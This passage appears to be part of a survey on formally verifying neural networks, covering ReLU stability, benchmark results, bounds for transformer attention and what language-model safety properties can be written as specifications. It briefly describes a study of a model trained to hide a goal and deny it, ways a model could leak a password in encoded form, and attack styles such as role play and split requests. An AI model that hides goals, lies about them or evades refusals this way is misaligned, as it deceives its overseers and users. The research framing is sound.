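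Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study how this extends to deeper networks. With d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n units per layer, the number of linear pieces grows at most like n^(h·d). For two hidden layers of 100 units, this bound is about 10^8 pieces with two inputs and 10^20 with five. Froese and colleagues prove that no general method can do much better than going through the pieces one by one, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

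The exponent also includes the network's depth. Even with a single input, the problem is NP-hard if the network can have any number of layers. A low input dimension therefore helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee an easy proof. For example, the networks in the LSNC-ReLU drone benchmark have only 275 parameters and six inputs, yet only two of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition proved any of the benchmark's properties.

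### How a tiny region makes up for many inputs

Local robustness lets every pixel vary, so dividing the input region into smaller pieces is infeasible. A small radius still helps because it fixes most ReLU units on or off. The survey *SoK* (2020) calls a unit stable in a region if its input provably keeps the same sign throughout. The verifier never has to split a stable unit into separate on and off cases.

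A unit in the first layer receives z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. If no pixel moves by more than ε, z moves by at most

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The unit is stable if z at the original image is further than that from zero. As an invented example, suppose a layer has 300 units, each with 784 weights of average size 0.05, so the sum in brackets is 39.2. Suppose also that z at the original image is spread evenly between −4 and 4 across the units.

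| ε | Largest change in z | Unstable units | On/off combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 29 | about 5 × 10^8 |
| 0.1 | 3.92 | 294 | about 3 × 10^88 |

In later layers, the verifier has only estimated bounds on each unit's input. If those bounds are loose, it has to treat some units that never switch as unstable.

When every unit is stable, the network is a single linear formula within the region. The verifier can then find the exact worst case by adding up one term per pixel, so 784 free inputs take hardly more computation than five.

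The MetaRoom benchmark, which tests whether an image classifier tolerates slight camera movements, depends on this effect. The camera's position along an axis or its angle around one is the only physical quantity that varies. The designers replaced that quantity with a separate range for each of 5,376 pixel values. The input set is larger than necessary because the pixels can change independently, but the ranges stay narrow because the camera movements are so small. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

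### Networks that are easy to bound

Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes two image classifiers with identical layouts, one of which took about a hundred times longer to verify. Verification time depended more on how many units the verifier could not prove stable than on the total number. It also rose with the number of wrong classes that quick bounds could not rule out, because each needed a further check.

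A network with 1,000 units, 100 of which need splitting, is probably much easier to verify than a network with 200 units that all need it, because the first has up to 2^100 cases (about 10^30) and the second up to 2^200 (about 10^60). *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) concludes that training can make a large network easier to verify than a smaller one by encouraging its units to stay on or off. Certified training, which rewards tight bounds, can have the same effect.

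### Is the number of parameters the barrier?

The early results encouraged the view that networks are hard to verify mainly because they are big. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), exact methods worked only on very small networks. In 2021 Albarghouthi put the limit for constraint-based tools, the family that includes Reluplex, at around 100,000 ReLU units. He called this small by modern standards and recommended training networks with fewer units.

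If size were the main barrier, the networks with the most parameters should have the most unsettled properties. These are α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks in 2026, from Ladner and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
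| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGGNet16 but the most unsettled properties. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformers' properties, at about a second each, but α,β-CROWN could confirm only 123.

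Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Many of the 67 million parameters in TLL Verify Bench are zeros. Its networks use a design called a two-level lattice, and the designers had to pack several separate computing paths into one ordinary network so that more tools could read it. The largest networks in the series combine only 64 linear formulas in two variables. PyRAT settled each of the 32 instances in under 20 seconds.

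The cGAN networks are not padded in this way, and some also contain vision transformers. But 12 of the 20 settled instances are counterexamples, which a lucky search can find in a network of any size. The other eight are proofs, and the totals don't show how many of them involved the largest network.

VGGNet16 is the clearest case, because all 18 results are proofs about the same network of 138 million parameters, but their difficulty varied widely. PyRAT completed 15 in less than a minute each. α,β-CROWN needed about 18 minutes for each of the other three, close to the 20-minute limit, and no other tool proved more than one of them. These three presumably had the most free pixels, but Ladner and colleagues do not list the number for each instance.

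The vision transformers are hard to verify partly because they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. α,β-CROWN left fewer instances unsettled on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which are at least 30 times larger than the transformers but have the same number of inputs, a similar selection of test images and the same 100-second limit. Both benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could easily certify, so the success rates would have been higher on ordinary test images.

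The stated number of inputs can also overstate the size of the problem. Ladner and colleagues list 400 to 800 inputs for the networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, but the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of them vary. Seven tools settled every instance of that benchmark.

With more parameters, each round of bounding takes longer and needs more memory, and extra layers tend to loosen the bounds. PyRAT took at least 34 seconds for every VGGNet16 proof, compared with one or two seconds for most ACAS Xu queries, a manageable increase for a network 10,000 times larger. Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of explosive growth in verification time, which comes from the number of cases the verifier has to consider. That number depends on how many inputs are free, how wide their ranges are and how many units are unstable.

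### Which cases a proof covers

The inputs of an ACAS Xu network are five physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a whole class of encounters by giving a range for each. Property 3, for example, covers every encounter with a fast intruder that is close, straight ahead and approaching, not just variations on recorded flights.

The ten properties together leave out many situations that the networks could face. The description of the cersyve benchmark makes this point by contrasting ACAS Xu with its own task, in which a safety certificate has to meet its conditions throughout a bounded state space. The benchmark's systems have two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. A proof can therefore cover every state within the chosen limits when there are few enough variables.

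With images, a tiny region does not give broad coverage. A certificate for one photograph of a cat covers only small changes to that photograph, so a second photograph of the same cat, taken a moment later, will almost certainly fall outside the region.

Increasing ε does not solve this, because a box around one picture has the wrong shape to stand for "all pictures of cats". If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, every picture can be altered into the same uniform grey. The boxes around a photograph of a cat and one of a ship would then both contain that grey image, and no classifier could give it both labels. Long before ε reaches 0.5, the box around a typical photograph contains pictures that actually show something else, or nothing at all.

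Some designers avoid this problem by putting an image generator in front of the network. In LinearizeNN, the network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera image. The benchmark has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A generator turns these into an image for the network. The verifier therefore handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the proof covers every image the generator can produce from the permitted ranges. Whether it also covers real camera images depends on how faithfully the generator draws the scene.

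### A formula for the output

Once the output condition is a formula, a verifier has a number to bound, such as the "cat" score minus the "ship" score. When designers have no formula for the property they want, they may use a proxy specification, which is a related condition that can be checked. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator receives a distance and draws a road scene with a vehicle that far ahead. No formula can determine how far away the vehicle appears, so a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires this estimate to be close to the requested distance. A proof establishes that the two networks agree within the permitted ranges. If the second network misjudges distances, a picture can satisfy the specification and still show the vehicle at the wrong distance.

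### A single run or known dynamics

ACAS Xu computes each advisory with 300 ReLU units in six layers. To verify a 159-second encounter as a whole, with an advisory every second, a verifier would have to chain together 159 runs, for a total of 47,700 units in 954 layers. It would also have to include the equations of motion between runs, and its bounds would get looser along the way.

Linking a network's runs into a chain requires equations for what happens between them. When those equations exist, a safety certificate can avoid analyzing the whole chain, because each of its conditions concerns at most one step.

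### How the tasks compare

The open-loop ACAS Xu properties have all five features. Proofs about whole encounters, where Bak and Tran found collisions, also depend on assumptions about how the intruder flies. Image robustness properties can still be written as a formula and checked over a single run. They involve many inputs but restrict them to a tiny region, so the proofs don't cover the range of pictures that a deployed classifier will receive. VGGNet16 is not small and, judging by its designer's description, wasn't trained to be easy to bound. Its 18 proofs suggest that a small enough region can compensate for that.

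| Task | Few free inputs or tiny region | Covers the cases of interest | Formula for the output | Single run or known dynamics | Small or easy to bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one advisory | yes, 5 inputs | yes, within each property | yes | yes, single run | yes |
| ACAS Xu, whole encounter | yes | yes, if the intruder flies straight | yes | only with an assumed intruder | yes |
| cersyve safety certificates | yes, 2 to 6 inputs | yes, within the chosen limits | yes | yes, known dynamics | yes |
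| CIFAR-10 robustness with certified training | yes, tiny region | no | yes | yes, single run | yes |
| VGGNet16 robustness | yes, few pixels or small changes | no | yes | yes, single run | no |
| cGAN image generation | yes, 5 inputs | partly, small ranges only | proxy only | yes, single run | not the largest networks |

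## How far do the methods carry over to transformers and text?

α,β-CROWN proved 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. If size were the only obstacle, similar proofs about GPT-2 should be within reach. But GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network with operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and its input is text, which can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can.

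### What attention computes

Inside a transformer, every token has its own list of numbers, which starts as the token's embedding and changes from layer to layer. Attention is the operation that moves information from one token to another. An attention head multiplies each token's list by three tables of weights to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, the head compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to that point:

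s_j = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where d is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights:

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_i)).

The head then outputs a₁v₁ + … + aᵢvᵢ. The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its key vectors have 64 entries. On a text of 1,000 tokens, it computes about 72 million attention scores, each a sum of 64 products. By comparison, an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units.

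### Products, softmax and normalization

Attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, because both the query and the key depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to bound each product between two planes, much as CROWN bounds a ReLU unit between two lines.

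Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k each lie between −1 and 1. Then (q + 1)(k + 1) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives a lower plane:

qk ≥ −q − k − 1.

The plane equals the product wherever q or k is −1, but at q = k = 1 it gives −3, while the product is 1. Splitting into cases helps less than it does with ReLU. A verifier that splits a ReLU unit into "on" and "off" gets two exactly linear cases, but if it halves the range of q, each half still contains a product, and the largest error only falls from 4 to 2.

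Softmax adds another difficulty, because every attention weight depends on all the scores. If two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1, either weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is always 10, since the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately could only guarantee an output between 2.4 and 17.6.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, build the rule that the weights add up to 1 into their bounds. In their example, three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. If we used only these ranges, the second weight could tie with the first at 0.5. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

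Bounds also get looser when a verifier treats a token's attention weight and its value as independent, since both depend on the same token. Suppose token B has a score of 0 and a value of 0, and token A has a score of 2u and a value of 1 − u, for some u between 0 and 1. As u grows, A gets more attention but its value falls, and the output is never more than 0.5. A verifier that multiplies A's highest possible weight, 0.88, by its highest possible value, 1, gets an upper bound of 0.88, even though no input produces both at once.

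The last awkward operation is layer normalization, which subtracts a list's average from each of its numbers and divides by their spread. When the numbers are nearly equal, the division magnifies small changes. If we ignore a small constant that prevents division by zero, (0.01, −0.01) becomes (1, −1), while (−0.01, 0.01) becomes (−1, 1). However uncertain the input is, no number in a normalized list of length n can exceed √(n − 1) before the fixed scaling that follows. For GPT-2 small, with n = 768, this limit is 27.7. Typical entries are around 1, so the limit is too loose to prove much by itself.

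### Where the computational hardness comes from

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, and presents an exact way to bound it once the range of every score is known. When the tokens are sorted by value, the largest possible output comes from giving some number of the top tokens their highest scores and the rest their lowest. With 1,000 tokens there are 1,001 possible cutoffs, so a program can try them all.

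Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, reaches a different diagnosis. He studies a single head with fixed weights and asks for the largest value that some chosen combination of its outputs can take. Whether a computer can find that value efficiently depends on what is free to vary:

| What can vary | Finding the exact worst case |
|---|---|
| The scores, independently within known ranges, with fixed values | easy, by sorting |
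| Every token except the one that supplies the query, within boxes or ellipsoids | takes polynomial time |
| Any token, chosen from a list of candidates | takes polynomial time |
| The query token and one other token, each within a box | NP-hard |

When the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token, and the problem splits into smaller ones. When the query varies together with a key, their product can encode a hard graph-partitioning problem, even with only two tokens. If the score between the two tokens can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no efficient method can always approximate the answer to within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP.

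The two accounts can be reconciled because *Vertex-Softmax* starts from given ranges for the scores, whereas Ataei's hardness proof concerns which scores the inputs can produce. A poor softmax bound can still be the main reason a particular tool returns "unknown".

Ataei also tested his own bounds on every head of GPT-2 small. They were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each test perturbed the inputs of one head in isolation. A proof about the whole model would have to carry bounds through 12 layers. From the second layer on, the query generally depends on every earlier token, including ones whose embeddings vary.

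### From sentiment classifiers to GPT-2

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published one of the first verifiers for transformers in 2020. They worked with classifiers of at most three layers that label reviews as positive or negative, and allowed the embeddings of one or two words to vary within a small region. In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues certified regions with average radii up to 28 times larger. They handled networks of up to 12 layers and also covered attacks that replace many words with synonyms at once. These networks were small by the standards of the time, and each assigned a single label to a sentence.

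The competition's benchmark for transformers is smaller still. Ladner and colleagues describe two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, and three attention heads each. They cut a CIFAR-10 image into 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens. The designers kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. After training, batch normalization only scales and shifts its inputs by constants, so a verifier does not have to approximate it. The two networks classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Even with these simplifications and a perturbation radius of only 1/255, α,β-CROWN could not prove or disprove every property.

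Zhang, Huang and colleagues analyzed GPT-2 itself, and some of their results concern the first layer, where their bounds rest on calculation alone. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in that layer that detect repeated words. The team took 60 sentences that repeat a name and checked whether each head's strongest attention stays on the same token when every number in every embedding can change by up to ε. At ε = 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one. At ε = 0.002, they certified neither head on any sentence.

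For deeper layers and for the model's output, Zhang, Huang and colleagues approximate the whole stack of layers by a linear formula and add an allowance for the error. They can calculate an allowance that provably covers the error, but on a four-layer test network it was at least 75 times the error they estimated from samples. They use the sampled estimate instead, multiplied by 1.5 or 2 for safety, and found no violation in 450 attempts to break the resulting certificates. They call these results sound, but a sample can miss the largest error, so their claims about the whole of GPT-2 rest partly on testing.

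Ladner and Althoff (2026) wanted to compare parts of GPT-2 with simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them, but could not carry the input set through all the layers. They write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Instead, they ran sample sentences through the model and built a new region around the results at each layer. Their proofs hold for everything in those regions, but do not show that the regions contain everything the earlier layers can produce.

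Certified training made image classifiers easier to bound, and a similar approach might help with transformers, such as limiting how fast a model's outputs can change as its embeddings change. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue against this option in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. They say such limits force a head to spread its attention, while many tasks need a head to pick out exactly one earlier token. The limits also multiply from layer to layer, so the final guarantee is usually weak.

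### Where memory runs out

Verifying a large model also takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models on several graphics processors and tested them on two processors. One technique divides the weights and CROWN's intermediate tables between the processors. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, it reduced peak memory on each processor from 26.8 gigabytes to 13.5, but it loosened the bounds in networks with more layers. The other stores each layer's weights in pieces and reassembles them only when the calculation reaches that layer. It does not change the bounds, and it cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

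Those savings apply to a single round of bounding and disappear once the verifier starts splitting into cases, because the weights are then a tiny part of what it stores. α-CROWN keeps a separate adjustable slope for each combination of unstable unit, output being bounded and open case. For one MNIST classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, and adding a second processor saved no memory.

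One of the competition's vision transformers shows the same imbalance. Its weights fill 0.3 megabytes, but ten rounds of splitting, which produced only 78 cases, used about a gigabyte of memory on each processor. The run established that the software works on a transformer, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin do not report that it proved anything.

A language model would need even more slopes. A verifier proves that a CIFAR-10 classifier's answer stays the same by comparing the correct class with the nine others. For a language model, it would have to compare the most probable next token with every other token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. Quick bounds would rule out most of these, but each remaining token would need its own slopes.

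### Texts of unlimited length

The general verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a program given enough time can always reach an answer. If a text can have any length, there may be no such program. Bollig proves that no program can correctly decide, for every recurrent network, whether some text makes its output reach one half. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a text token by token and carries a list of numbers forward.

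The proof packs a string of digits into a single number. If the stored number is p and the next digit is u, the network replaces p with (u + p)/2. Reading 1, 0, 1 takes the number from 0 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. A network with two such numbers can compare two strings of any length, so it can encode Post's correspondence problem, which asks whether two sets of matching blocks can ever spell out the same string. No program can solve this problem in general.

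Similar limits apply to transformers. Bollig notes that the general architecture can simulate any computer, and considers it an open question for which kinds of transformer any interesting properties can be decided. In 2024, Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied encoders, which are transformers that read text without generating any. They proved that no program can decide, for every idealised encoder, whether some input makes it accept. The problem becomes decidable if the encoder stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, but some versions are NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve them.

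These theorems depend on assumptions that deployed language models don't meet. Bollig's construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, but an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits. Deployed models also have a maximum text length. These limits make the number of possible inputs finite, so a program could in principle check them all.

### Counting the prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A machine that ran a billion of them per second would need 10^91 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but an attacker could still enter them.

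Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try every possible prompt before declaring the model safe. Suppose it has tried every prompt but one and found nothing wrong. A second model might give the same answers to all of those prompts and a forbidden answer to the last. The results so far don't distinguish the two models, so the verifier can't declare the first one safe. In the worst case, the number of queries therefore grows in proportion to the number of possible prompts.

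This argument does not apply to a verifier that uses the weights, because it can check whole regions of inputs at once, as Reluplex did. Ataei's result on candidate lists is an example for text. If each of 20 tokens has 10 candidates, there are 10^20 possible sentences, but finding the exact worst case for one attention head requires computing only about 2,000 scores and doing a short search. This works because each token's candidates don't depend on the other tokens. After one layer of attention, each token's possible values depend on the other tokens, and no short list covers the next layer's possible inputs.

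Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a limited number of states, for which verification algorithms already exist. So far their construction covers a transformer with one layer. As written, it starts by filling in a table with an entry for every pair of strings up to a chosen length. With 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 10^20 entries, so the approach would need a much more selective table before it could help with an ordinary vocabulary.

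### Text has no natural epsilon

The tiny regions in proofs about images made some sense because changing brightness by one step rarely alters what a picture shows. Text has no such unit, since even the smallest possible change to a prompt, adding, removing or replacing one character, can reverse its meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". Meaning can also stay the same when a prompt is completely reworded.

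The number of edited tokens is also a poor way to define the region of inputs to verify. A 20-token prompt has about 2 million neighbours that differ in one token and about 2 × 10^12 that differ in two. Almost none of them mean the same as the original, so there is no reason to require the same answer for all of them.

A list of synonyms comes closer to what people have in mind, and it contains only real sentences. But the list then defines the specification, and it can be wrong. Ladner and Althoff took synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's most probable next token changed in 21% of cases. They see this as a sign that the model is fragile. Some of the changes may be harmless or even correct, though, since the best continuation can depend on exact wording, so it is questionable to require that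 a one-step prediction stay the same.

When a sentence has many words with many synonyms, there are too many possible substitutions to check one by one. Ladner and Althoff therefore enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, so that a verifier can check every combination at once. The region also contains every mixture of the synonyms' embeddings, such as the point halfway between "doctor" and "physician", which doesn't correspond to any word.

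Research on transformers most often uses a small box around the original embeddings, as for images. The box is easy to verify and makes it easy to compare methods, but it may contain no other sentence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that their radii of 0.001 and 0.002 covered 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token by another. By this measure, the original is the only text among the infinitely many points that such a certificate covers.

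### safeNLP, a benchmark about chatbots

safeNLP is the only language benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, and its subject sounds close to what people want from a chatbot. Part of it uses a collection of messages in which users ask whether they are talking to a machine. Marco Casadio and the other designers cite European legislation that requires chatbots to admit this when asked. The rest concerns medical questions, where bad advice could do harm.

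The designers built each specification in the following steps:

1. They take a sentence from the "positive" class, for example "Are you a robot?"
2. They generate variations by altering characters, swapping words, and having a language model called Vicuna reword the sentence.
3. A second language model, Sentence-BERT, embeds the variations, and each ends up as a list of 30 numbers.
4. They draw the smallest box that contains all these lists.
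5. The specification requires a small classifier to label every point in the box "positive".

The verifier analyses only the classifier, which is more like an aircraft controller than a chatbot, apart from its number of inputs. It has 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU units and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters, fewer than an ACAS Xu network. The designers also trained it to resist attacks inside these boxes.

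If B is the box and z a list of 30 numbers, a proof establishes that

for all z in B, the "positive" score exceeds the "negative" score.

Guaranteeing that the chatbot admits it is a machine requires two more things. First, Sentence-BERT has to embed the user's message in B. Nobody has verified Sentence-BERT, which is itself a transformer, and an unusual spelling might put the message outside B. Second, the system has to act on the label. The proof guarantees the response to messages in B if the system answers every "positive" label with a fixed sentence such as "I am an AI system", but it doesn't cover replies written by a language model.

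The designers suggest the first kind of use, with verified classifiers acting as filters in front of larger systems. Even then, the guarantee is of limited help with any particular message, because the system has to compute the message's embedding to check whether it lies in B, and it can then run the classifier to get the label. The proof is useful before deployment, as assurance about messages that nobody has sent yet, and how useful it is depends on how many of those messages will fall inside the boxes.

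### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of embeddings and the sentences it is supposed to represent. A box-shaped region can contain points that it shouldn't and miss sentences that it should contain.

The surplus comes from the box's geometry. In two dimensions, paraphrases at (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce a box that also includes (1, 0) and (0, 1), which may have no paraphrases nearby. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and a few dozen paraphrases can't be close to most of them. In an invented example with one paraphrase at a corner of this box and 30 others at the neighbouring corners, the convex hull of the 31 points fills about 4 parts in 10^33 of the box's volume. The verifier has to prove the property for the rest of the box too.

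Some of that extra space may contain sentences with a different meaning, and the specification then gives them the wrong label. Other parts may contain no sentences, so a counterexample found there is a list of 30 numbers that no message produces. It reveals a fault in the specification, but not necessarily in the classifier. This happens less often with images, because any list of pixel values within the permitted range can be displayed as a picture.

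Larger boxes include more of the rewordings that the designers did not think of, but also more points where the property is false or meaningless. The number of variations generated in step 2 affects the same trade-off.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured how much the choice of region can matter by comparing two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on sentences from film reviews. Within a box of radius 0.002, both heads passed essentially every check. Within the region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, one head kept its strongest attention on the same token in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of paraphrases, and the other in 0% to 57%. The certificates for the small box were correct, but they did not indicate that the two heads would behave differently when the sentence was reworded.

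### Feeding the answer back in

All of this concerns a single step of the model, but a chatbot's answer may take hundreds. For aircraft and drones, the slack in the bounds accumulates from one step to the next. It accumulates differently in a language model because each step ends with the choice of a whole token.

Under greedy decoding, this can help the verifier. If it proves that "Sorry" is the most probable first token for every prompt in X, the first token is fixed and only the prompt varies at the second step. Bak and Tran's rounding had a similar effect on the aircraft's position. A verifier could in principle prove an entire answer one token at a time, with each proof covering a slightly longer text.

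Every prompt in X would have to produce exactly the same answer, word for word. People rarely want that, and it rarely holds. If 1% of prompts switched to a different token at each step, independently of the other steps, only 37% would still be giving the original answer after 100 tokens. After a one-word change, GPT-2 switched to a different token at a single step in 21% of cases.

When two different tokens are possible at a step, the verifier can follow both, but two options at each of 100 steps make about 10^30 answers. It could instead merge the options into one region that covers both embeddings, but this brings points that match no token into the answer as well. Every later token can attend to that region, so the effect of these extra points spreads through the rest of the calculation.

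No published experiment seems to have measured how bounds behave when a language model takes its own output as input. The closest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which also repeat one operation for every token. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports how far one token's embedding can move before a certificate fails, depending on how long ago the network processed that token. The method tracks up to 2,048 sources of uncertainty and merges the rest at each step.

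The researchers expected the certified radius for a token 1,024 steps back to be at least a tenth of the radius for the most recent token on at least 80% of documents. The median ratio was between 1% and 12% for LSTM networks and below 0.004% for GRU networks. In one GRU network, the time to compute each bound rose from 0.09 seconds at 16 steps to 8.3 seconds at 1,024. The certified radius never reached zero, but for the GRU networks the guarantee covered almost no change to the distant token.

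Sampling further increases the number of possible answers. If the program keeps only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, there are up to 50^100, or about 10^170, answers of 100 tokens. Limits on the probability of a bad answer also get looser with length, because an answer's probability is a product with one factor per token. If the verifier's limit on each factor is 10% too high, its limit on the probability of a 100-token answer is almost 14,000 times too high.

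## Which safety properties of a language model can be written as specifications?

Even if a verifier had unlimited time and memory and could settle any query about any language model, someone would still have to write the query. An engineer can write "the answer never contains this exact 20-token string" in a line of code. Specifying "the model never deceives the user" raises problems that computing power can't solve, although the sentence looks just as simple.

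### Trying to write "never deceives the user"

A specification usually has the form "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", meaning that the model's output f(x) satisfies the property ψ for every input x in the set X. For a language model, X is easy to define but huge, because it contains every conversation up to the model's maximum length. To handle sampling, x can also include the random numbers that pick the tokens, so that f(x) is a single answer.

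For the 20-token string, ψ is a program that takes only the answer as input and compares each stretch of 20 consecutive tokens in it with the string.

Suppose a user asks whether a bridge is open and the model answers "Yes". This could be deception, depending on several things outside the text, including whether the bridge is open and what the model takes to be true. If the answer is false because the training data had the wrong opening date, it is an honest mistake. It also won't mislead a user who has just come from the closed bridge and is testing the model. A true answer can deceive too. If the bridge has closed since the morning, the reply "It was open this morning" misleads a user who takes it as a yes.

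The condition therefore has to look more like ψ(x, y, w, b, h), where x is the input, y the answer, w the state of the world, b the model's beliefs and h the listener's reactions. A verifier has x, y and the weights. The weights presumably determine b, but nobody has a formula for extracting b from them.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conversation x and the answer y are not enough to specify honesty. The experiment used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one was trained to have the goal, so its denial is a lie, while the other model's is true. Any condition that depends only on x and y classifies both models the same way, so it is wrong about one of them.

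Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. As evidence of a belief, they accept clear evidence in the conversation, such as the result of a database search, the model's assertion of the belief when it has no incentive to say otherwise, or training that required it to absorb the fact. Only the first kind appears in the transcript, so a specification could require that answers never contradict a search result in the conversation. That would cover a useful part of honesty, although a program would still have to work out what each answer asserts.

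### Scoring six properties

This table scores six properties people might want from a chatbot against the five conditions that made proofs about small networks feasible, on the assumption that users can type anything.

| Property | Few free inputs or tiny region | Covers the cases of interest | Formula for the output | Single run or known dynamics | Small or easy to bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
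| Fixed output format | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Not repeating a secret | no | yes | yes, for the exact wording | yes | no |
| Refusing a class of dangerous requests | no | only if someone can define the class | proxy only | only within one conversation | no |
| Honesty | no | no, the input omits most of the facts | only for facts stated in the conversation | no, it depends on the listener | no |
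| Not pursuing hidden goals | no | no, nobody can list the relevant situations | no | no | no |
| Accepting correction | no | partly, for explicit stop commands | partly, for explicit stop commands | only in a modelled environment | no |

Every entry in the first and last columns is "no" because every token of the prompt can vary and the model is large. With unlimited computing power, neither column would matter. The three middle columns determine whether a proof would be worth having.

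A fixed format does well on all three. Suppose a pharmacy's software needs every answer to be a drug name followed by a number between 0 and 500. A short program can check this, and X can include every possible prompt. The model takes many steps to produce an answer, but the rule that links them is known exactly. But an answer in the right format can still contain the wrong dose.

Secrets are harder than they look. A model that never outputs a password in its exact form might still spell it backwards or put one letter on each line. If the password is part of the model's hidden instructions, a stronger specification can rule out every such trick. Let s and s′ be any two possible passwords, and require

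for all x, s and s′: f(x, s) = f(x, s′).

If a model's answer never depends on a password in its input, the answer can't leak the password in any encoding. Computer security specialists call this property noninterference. Specifying it requires comparing two runs of the same network, and version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format can express such comparisons. But noninterference is too strict for a model that has to use the secret, for example to tell users whether they have typed the right password. It also doesn't apply directly to secrets that the model memorised in training, because those are in the weights rather than the input.

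There are two ways to specify the refusal of dangerous requests. The input set X can contain only dangerous requests, and the output condition ψ can require a fixed refusal sentence. The output condition is then trivial, but someone has to define which requests are dangerous. Alternatively, X can contain every prompt, and ψ can require that the answer give no dangerous help. Someone then has to make the same judgement about answers instead of requests. Neither version covers a user who splits a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts and asks them in separate conversations.

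### Why attacks on images are easier to define

Researchers who study image classifiers avoid most of this trouble. Rando and colleagues attribute the difference to how the property relates to the input. An attack on a picture of a cat counts only if the altered picture still shows a cat, because a classifier that answers "dog" when shown a dog is correct. Researchers therefore kept the altered picture within a small distance ε of the original.

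Harmful text, by contrast, is unwelcome whatever the prompt. There is no original input that the prompt must stay close to, so X becomes the set of all texts. Attackers have used role play, very long prompts, strings of gibberish and persuasion spread over many turns. Rando and colleagues could not find a restricted version of the problem that would let researchers compare attacks and defences, as ε does for images.

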